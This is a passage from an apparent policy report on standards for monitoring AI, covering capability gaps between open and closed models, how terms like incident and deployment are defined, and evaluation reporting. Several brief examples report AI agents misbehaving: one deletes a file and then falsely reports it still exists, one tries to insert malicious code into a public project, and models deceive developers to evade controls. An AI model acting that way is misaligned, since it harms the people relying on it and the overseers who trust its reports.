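| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

The second row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an independent programmer's analysis of the index. Most of the spread is compatible with a single set of facts, since a model can be better at some tasks than others. The two government institutes also reached the same answer on hacking using largely different tests, which is good evidence that monitors can agree once they ask the same question.

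Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-weight model for coding. CAISI agreed that this was probably true if "coding" included hacking as well as software engineering. On software engineering alone, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's tests, slightly better on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. CAISI rejected the stronger claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because the model did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark. This disagreement is about how well the model writes software, and testing it on new tasks that neither side has published could settle it.

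The same applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was two months behind on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks and eight on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public and private tests, estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. This could also explain much of the difference between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight. The post warns that private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that may serve them badly. Poor hosting is less likely to explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran the model itself.

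V4 Pro's lag also varied between UK AISI's tests, and one result fell outside the headline range of four to seven months. On short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it came out. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on that test. UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

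Monitors also disagree about the trend. CAISI found that the gap was widening, and the index cited by The Decoder showed it holding steady, but UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. UK AISI used a fixed subset of 70 short tasks to compare old and new models fairly, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the large jumps that closed models had made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index. The gap may have widened again, or Epoch AI's tasks may be harder for open-weight models. Running both sets of tasks on both models would show which explanation is right.

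### How definitions get lost

UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. NDTV nevertheless opened its report by presenting the four-to-seven-month figure as a comparison of Chinese and American models in general. A summary by the United Nations University (UNU) put six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, within 25 points of each other on Arena. In Stanford's data, only the four American companies were that close. Alibaba was 54 points behind the leader and DeepSeek was 79 behind.

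In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record". If this gap was on the Arena measure, it was not the lowest, because Stanford gives a gap of 0.4% for February 2025. A percentage is almost impossible to check if its scale isn't given.

### Capacity, incident and deployment

A data centre's "capacity" can mean what its owner plans, what builders have finished or what is running. It can also cover the power of the whole facility or only that of its computers (IT power). In September 2026 an analyst could correctly have given the capacity of the Abilene site as 1,200 MW (the planned power of the whole campus), 824 MW (the planned power of its computers) or 618 MW (the part that Oracle had delivered). The first figure is almost twice the last.

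The same ambiguity affects world totals. UNU puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts and compares it with New York State's peak demand, which suggests that the figure means facility power. Epoch AI assumes that a facility uses 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computers, so the computers themselves would use roughly 21 to 25 gigawatts. If 29.6 gigawatts were IT power, the sites would need about 36 to 41. These differences disappear once a monitor states the stage of construction, what the figure includes and the date, and any remaining disagreement is about facts, such as whether a building has opened.

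Definitions of "incident" differ mainly on whether somebody has to suffer harm. An AI agent that deletes a company's database has caused harm. One that tries to delete it and fails because of a backup system has caused a near miss, and one that has permission to delete it is a hazard. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. California's SB 53 also counts some cases in which nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore have to report an event to California that isn't a serious incident under the EU's law.

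"Deployment" may or may not include use inside the company. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Under this definition, a company could truthfully say it had not deployed a model that its engineers had used every day for six months. Monitors who care about accidents inside the company need a definition that includes internal use. The choice also affects comparisons between countries, since CAISI's eight-month figure covers only publicly released models, and either country may have better unreleased ones. Epoch AI's tables largely avoid the problem by recording how people can access each model, using categories such as "open weights", "API access" and "unreleased".

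### Would two monitors classify a case alike?

Several organisations have tried to define such terms. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses count as hazards.

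Two monitors would probably agree on clear cases. For example, when an agent in a British test tried to insert malicious code into a public project and the maintainer refused, the result was a hazard. The monitors might well disagree about the job cuts at Barclays, because whether lawful redundancies harm a community is debatable. The Loss of Control Observatory's gym waiting list case is also doubtful under the OECD's definition, because losing a place in a class fits none of the listed harms well. The words "indirectly" and "plausibly" leave further room for judgement.

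ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard from 2022, defines basic AI terms for engineers and companies, but its definitions can conflict with how monitors ordinarily use those terms. The standard calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside control. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 could attack weak networks "autonomously" when directed to, meaning that it needed no help along the way. A model pursuing a goal set by a person would not qualify as autonomous under the standard. The standard also treats deployment as installing or releasing a system in the environment where it will operate, which can include a company's own offices, so it conflicts with SB 53 on internal use.

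The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving and vision. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth roughly matches human ability. The levels are written descriptions, and choosing the one that best fits a system is difficult because AI abilities are uneven. Stanford reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks scored 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. Raters might disagree about a system's level if one goes by its best results and another by the simple tasks it still fails.

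Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) comes closer to a measurement. It sorts systems by how general they are and compares their performance with that of people who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. This works well for chess programs because human players have ratings. A general system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks to be "competent", but the paper doesn't specify which tasks to test. If a model beat the median skilled adult on 70 of one monitor's 100 tasks and 45 of another's, only the first monitor could call it competent, even though both had applied the definition correctly.

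None of the four schemes appears to have been published with a test of agreement between raters. The nearest evidence is the weighted kappa of 0.70 between the two experts who scored posts for the Observatory. That result is encouraging for a detailed scoring guide on one subject, but it is weak evidence that raters would apply the OECD's broader definition consistently.

Two monitors could run a proper, inexpensive test by separately classifying the same 100 events and comparing the results. They should correct for chance, because raw percentages can mislead when most cases fall into one category. If each monitor labels 90 of the 100 events as incidents, they would agree on about 82 even if they assigned the labels at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agreed on 86, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.22.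 The events should include plenty of borderline cases, since their classification depends most on how the terms are defined.

### A fixed vocabulary or a definition beside each figure

A fixed vocabulary lets monitors add up or compare one another's figures. Lawmakers also need one, because a company has to know in advance what it must report. But negotiating a vocabulary takes years, and the parties may agree on words vague enough for everyone to keep their own interpretation. Fixed terms can also become outdated as AI systems change.

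The alternative is to publish the definition with each figure, as the analysis by yaroslavvb does in a few lines. It defines the gap as the release date of an open-weight model minus the earliest date any closed model had reached the same score. It notes that this isn't the distance to the best closed model, which scored 60 when GLM-5.2 scored 51. It also gives the version of the index and the date of the data, and links to the code, so anyone who prefers another definition can recalculate the result.

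A score needs a date even when its definition hasn't changed. Between two editions of Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 to 146.5, while GPT-5's stayed at 150. The gap shrank from 5.4 points to 3.5 without a new version of either model.

The weakness of this approach is that people repeat figures without their definitions, as happened with UK AISI's. Even if two monitors explain their definitions clearly, a reader also can't convert one's four months into the other's eight. Fixed terms are therefore worth agreeing on where many organisations count the same kind of thing, such as incidents or megawatts. For a composite such as "months behind", a published definition is better, because there is no single correct way to combine hacking, mathematics and software, and a fixed formula would hide that choice. People are most likely to repeat the definition if it is part of the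 phrase they quote, such as "four months behind on short hacking tasks".

### Terms that measurement cannot settle

More measurement won't settle whether a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people disagree about what the term should mean. Disagreements about IT power or a release date are easier to settle, because monitors can inspect the equipment or look up the date. ISO/IEC 22989 requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, which many current chatbots arguably achieve. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under his definition, a system that performed well only after an enormous amount of training would be less intelligent than its scores suggest.

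Some companies also have a financial reason to prefer one definition of AGI over another, because their contracts depend on it or because they want to impress investors. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. That verification would partly determine how long Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue. A monitor that adopts one definition takes a side in this dispute. It can instead report which tasks a system completed, at what cost and how reliably, and let readers apply the definition they prefer.

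Whether an agent is "scheming" is partly a factual question and partly a conceptual one. Monitors can establish from logs that an agent deleted a file and then reported that the file was still there. Whether the agent was covertly pursuing a goal of its own depends partly on what it means for a model to have goals. Monitors who disagree about that can still agree on the number of false reports.

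## Common standards for methods and reports

Two monitors who define a term the same way can still publish numbers that aren't comparable, because they measured differently or didn't explain their methods. A standard could settle four things: how to measure, what a report must state, who is qualified and independent enough to do the work, and how monitors exchange data. Rules of all four kinds now exist for testing AI models, but most are voluntary and less than two years old.

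### How to make a measurement

On 30 January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and intended for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI. The comment period closed in March, but other institutes were still citing the draft in July.

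The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside testers.

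Under the guidance, evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings used to produce the answers if they want each model's best performance. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore acceptable if the report states which harness produced each.

Evaluators also have to record how they turned repeated attempts into a score. Suppose a model solves a certain task 20% of the time and a tester gives it five attempts:

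| Scoring rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 20% |
| At least one success in five | 67% |
| At least three successes in five | 6% |

Developers change these rules between models. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on the science test GPQA, which affects only the precision of the score. OpenAI made a more serious change on the mathematics test AIME. It scored the most common of 64 answers for o1 and of 8 answers for o3, and by GPT-5 it had apparently stopped taking the most common answer and added tools. Differences between these scores therefore reflect changes in OpenAI's procedure as well as in its models.

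According to NAAIMES, adjusting a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping 20–30% for the final test. That works for a benchmark with thousands of questions. But ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test that American and British institutes ran on Kimi K3, has only 41 tasks. The final test would contain 8 to 12 of them, and one lucky success could move the score by about ten points. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

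The guidance leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. These are the subjects governments argue about most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents next.

Even on simple benchmarks, an average score can hide how predictably a model fails. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a main objective alongside accuracy. Of two models that score 80%, one might always fail the same fifth of the questions, while the other might fail any question one time in five. A bank could work around the first model's weaknesses much more easily because it would know where to expect them.

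### What joint tests reveal

Written guidance can omit steps that its writers think are obvious, and a good way for institutes to find the missing steps is to test the same model together. In one of the network's joint exercises, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both an AI judge and human reviewers graded the answers.

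How well the safeguards worked varied by language and kind of harm. But the AI judge's reliability also varied, so some of the apparent difference between languages could come from the judge's errors. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches them all. If the judge also wrongly marks 2% of the safe English answers and 10% of the safe Telugu ones as unsafe, the measured rates will be about 12% and 19%. The institutes found that they needed translations that fitted the local culture, better-tested instructions for the judge, and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers, needs that a shared set of English questions would not have revealed.

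Results can also differ when the benchmark and the language are the same. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in CAISI's own report differs from its score in CAISI's joint report with UK AISI by about one task out of 41. Chance could explain the difference, and so could several causes that NAAIMES lists, such as a different reasoning setting or a host that runs a compressed version of the model. To find the cause, the institutes would need to compare the full logs, including the model version and settings for each run.

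### What a report has to state

Few published results include all the basic settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one of these settings, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. When a developer and an outside tester had reported the same result, the developers had filled in none of the relevant fields and the outside testers had filled in 16.6%.

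The 96.5% figure comes from a strict measure, in which a single missing setting counts against a result. Two other findings are more worrying. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

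STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers what developers' reports should state about tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It explains each requirement, gives an example of a good answer and includes a template. Outsiders can also score a company's report against the requirements, so the standard could work without the company's cooperation.

In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists about 30 items, most of them optional, including the harm, the people affected and the system involved. The framework is also voluntary, so a national regulator can keep its own form. A database that adopted it would still count the job cuts at Barclays as an incident if its editors considered them a harm, but another monitor could see why the database counted them and exclude them from its own count.

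Some details are too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) dividing the results of biological tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that stay private. Information would move to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. This caution is sensible for a test question about growing a virus, but evaluators could publish the number of attempts and the model's settings without helping a terrorist. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), says that evaluators should explain why they developed a test, what risk it examines and the contexts to which the results apply, all of which they could do without revealing any of the questions.

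### Who may do the assessing

AEF-1, a standard from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. Several evaluators have adopted it, including SecureBio, which helped write it. SecureBio discloses its funding, chooses its own methods and states which model versions it could test. Developers may ask it to remove confidential information but not unfavourable results. If it removes anything, it says whether the removal affects the conclusions.

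SecureBio did not get enough time with GPT-6 Astra despite the standard, but the standard made the shortage public. NPR quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, as saying that companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal requirements would change this. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

Disclosure would also help readers judge conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from inside the company. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff, and that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

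Strict independence rules could exclude many qualified people. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and the safety consultant Robin Bloomfield, quoted by NPR, expects experts to have crossed paths professionally. Disclosure and a waiting period between jobs are more practical for now than a ban.

AEF-1 governs the conditions of an assessment but doesn't certify that the assessor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities. Separate endorsements make sense because a group that tests biological knowledge well may know little about computer security.

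### Exchanging the data

The same model can appear in different databases as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Software that treats these as three models will miss disagreements between testers, but merging names too readily may combine results for different versions.

Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository, gives each result the same fields, including the test settings and whether the developer, an outsider or both ran the test. Programs convert results from popular testing software into the format. Reuel and colleagues use it to trace each score to its source. For example, they trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to a score that the firm Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced section of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test.

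A shared format is probably the easiest of the four kinds of standard to adopt, because testers don't have to change how they test. Thirty organisations had contributed to the results that Reuel and colleagues examined. But a shared format can't supply a setting that the original tester never recorded.

### Nuclear inspectors and human rights investigators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency compares what a country reports, what the agency collects itself, and all other information, including open sources. The agency searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new material to its open-source database twice a day. Software tags each item and ranks its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Each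 analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this.

Open sources are useful to the IAEA partly because it has official declarations to compare them with. If a trade journal mentions a new enrichment plant, analysts can check whether the country declared it. Outsiders who monitor AI development usually have no such declarations to check when they find a new data centre. Companies do send some information to officials in California and the EU, but most of it isn't public and it isn't a full inventory of chips.

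The IAEA also checks a facility's accounts:

Missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors could apply this to chips. If a company started the year with 100,000 chips, bought 20,000, sold 5,000 and had 113,000 at the end, 2,000 would be missing. Krawec thinks such hardware inventories are a long way off, because they need an authority that can demand them.

The comparison fails for AI capability. Two laboratories that weigh the same plutonium should get nearly the same answer, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. AI capability has no settled physical unit, and the same model can get very different scores with different harnesses, as Astra did. Computing work does have a unit, but it is only an input, and each year better training methods produce more capability from the same amount. Models are also easy to copy, so an inspector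 who accounts for one copy of a model's weights can't conclude that there are no others.

Human rights investigators, like monitors who collect screenshots of misbehaving agents, rely on online material that can be altered or deleted. The Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020 by the University of California, Berkeley's Human Rights Center and the UN human rights office, explains how to find, preserve and verify such material so that it could serve as evidence in court. An investigator records where and when they found a post, saves a copy and computes its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Monitors could adopt these steps immediately, and would then still have a documented copy if a user later deleted the post.

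A hash can show that a screenshot hasn't changed since someone saved it, but not that the screenshot was genuine to begin with. Investigators can often check a video of an air strike by matching the buildings in it to satellite images. A screenshot of a chat with an AI model has nothing similar to match, and running the model again may produce a different answer, so the best check is usually the company's own log.

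### The arguments for and against

Supporters of common standards expect comparable results, easier checking and less selective reporting. Using the same method does make results comparable, but it also means that every monitor shares the method's mistakes, as everyone who relied on SWE-bench Verified did. Agreement between different tests, such as CAISI's and UK AISI's on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, is more convincing than agreement between two runs of the same test. Monitors should therefore standardise what they report before standardising their tests.

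Checking a test result takes less work when the original tester keeps complete records, because a second tester can repeat a random sample instead of the whole test. Suppose a developer claims that its model scored 90% on 1,000 questions, but the model gets only 35 of a random 50 right under the same settings. If the claim were correct, a score that low would occur in fewer than one in a thousand random samples. If the settings weren't recorded, the developer could blame the difference on the set-up.

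Standards are less effective against selective reporting. A company can follow a template for the tests it publishes and still leave out others. Preregistration, in which testers record their plans before seeing any results, would help. CAISI did something similar when it committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company could still run tests privately first and register only those with favorable results, so outsiders would need access to its records to detect this.

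Reports on AI tests will need to state the model version, the date, the settings and the number of attempts long after the current benchmarks are useless. Standards can therefore require these details despite the most common objection, that AI changes too fast for standards. NIST, which partly agrees with that objection, is preparing a general standard on AI testing to hand over to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It has deliberately avoided prescribing particular methods because they change so quickly. The danger is that such a standard could be so general that almost any test complies.

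Developers may also train their models to pass a fixed test. In July 2026 NIST started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. The programme uses the same data and scoring rules for every model and makes the results public, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). It will begin with a few tasks and a limited number of outside models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early scores. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely private and compares models' scores on those and the rest. A model that does much better on the less secret questions may have seen them.

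Another NIST draft takes the opposite approach, giving organisations a four-stage method for building tests for their own needs, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital choosing a system should probably build its own test. But two hospitals with different tests could not compare their scores, so the method is less useful for tracking progress across companies.

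Rival governments won't reveal their sources, but a common standard need not require them to. They can publish a method and a result while keeping a satellite's capabilities secret, or restrict joint work to public material. The biological evaluation working group described by NTI (2026), an American security non-profit, uses only public material, and its first line of work is making results comparable. Governments still find it difficult to agree on a claim that rests on a secret source, since the other side can't check it. China is also missing from the international network, and NIST has said that CAISI will use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests.

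Companies try to influence the rules. Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, asked for separate guidance on advanced AI in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and referred NIST to the group's reports. One of these, *Third-Party Assessments for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of room to decide against them. But developers know their systems best, so excluding them would make the rules worse. Civil rights organisations also commented, in National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments on that draft. Publishing them would be an easy way to let outsiders see whose suggestions it accepted.

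Finally, small monitors may not be able to do all the work. A university group with two staff can't run every test several times, and NAAIMES admits it doesn't know which steps such groups should put first. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises working out what decision the test will inform and starting with a light version. Software can also record most settings automatically. A short compulsory list with optional extras would add little work for a small group, though UK AISI reported in February that the network hadn't settled how flexible report templates should be.

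### Proposals for shared institutions

Krawec proposes a public database for AI, modelled on the IAEA's open-source database, with entries tagged by country, company, model and hardware. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Its main weakness would be circular reporting, because ten articles based on one press release would produce ten entries. Editors would need to link each entry to its original source, which takes more time than confirming a tag.

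*Signals in the Noise* proposes a larger body to watch for AI systems that escape human control. It would be international and federated, so that no single country controlled it. It would draw mainly on open sources, talk to AI companies, and use government AI institutes as a bridge to confidential data. The researchers think charitable funding could start it now. They consider the most important step to be securing long-term money from outside the industry.

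A small version of such a body is realistic, since the Loss of Control Observatory already does part of the job. Confidential data is the difficult part, because a charity can't make cloud companies share what they see, and an institute that receives such data may not be allowed to pass it on. The warning signs are still untested, so the body should first measure how often ordinary agents produce them. Otherwise it could waste time and lose credibility over false alarms.

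Another proposal is an open observatory for chip telemetry, the readings that AI chips already produce about their power use, temperature and memory. Publicly funded computing centres would publish these readings with a description of the work the chips were doing. The observatory could start with Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, on which researchers trained the open model Apertus. Others could use the data to develop ways to distinguish training from other work.

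Rahman and Tajdari told training runs from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy when the operator was honest. That may not be accurate enough if training runs are a small share of all jobs. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the method was wrong 1.8% of the time for both kinds of job, it would flag about 98 training runs and 178 other jobs. An operator can also falsify the readings, because they come from software it controls. The companies that volunteer would probably be the ones that worry monitors least. In its present form the observatory couldn't verify a treaty, but it is still worth building for research, because researchers need labelled examples to find out how easily someone could fool a method.

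Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit with the power to withdraw an assessor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. Evaluators apply AEF-1 to themselves, a weakness that this body would address. Accreditation would matter only if companies had to use accredited assessors, or if customers and insurers insisted on it.

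### What could start now

Monitors could adopt several of these standards without waiting for governments, while others depend on somebody's power to compel:

| Standard or institution | Can it start now? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum list of settings in every test report | Yes | Developers can ignore it |
| Shared data format for test results | Yes, and it is in use | Settings that testers never recorded |
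| Rules for preserving online evidence | Yes | Staff time |
| Public database of open sources | Yes | Funding, and duplicate reports |
| Joint tests by allied institutes | Yes | Agent tests still lack agreed guidance |
| Disclosure of assessors' access and conflicts | Yes, for those willing | No penalty for refusing |
| Accreditation that an assessor can lose | Partly | A legal or commercial reason for companies to require it |
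| One incident form for all countries | Partly | National laws define incidents differently |
| Chip inventories and trustworthy telemetry | Only as trials | Laws or a treaty, and hardware that resists tampering |
| Joint tests between the United States and China | Only on public models and harmless tasks | Agreement on access and secrecy |

The last of these could start with a small exercise in which American and Chinese institutes each download the same open-weight model, run the same public mathematics test and exchange their logs. Neither would reveal a secret, and they would learn whether they can agree on the model's score before they try to negotiate a limit.
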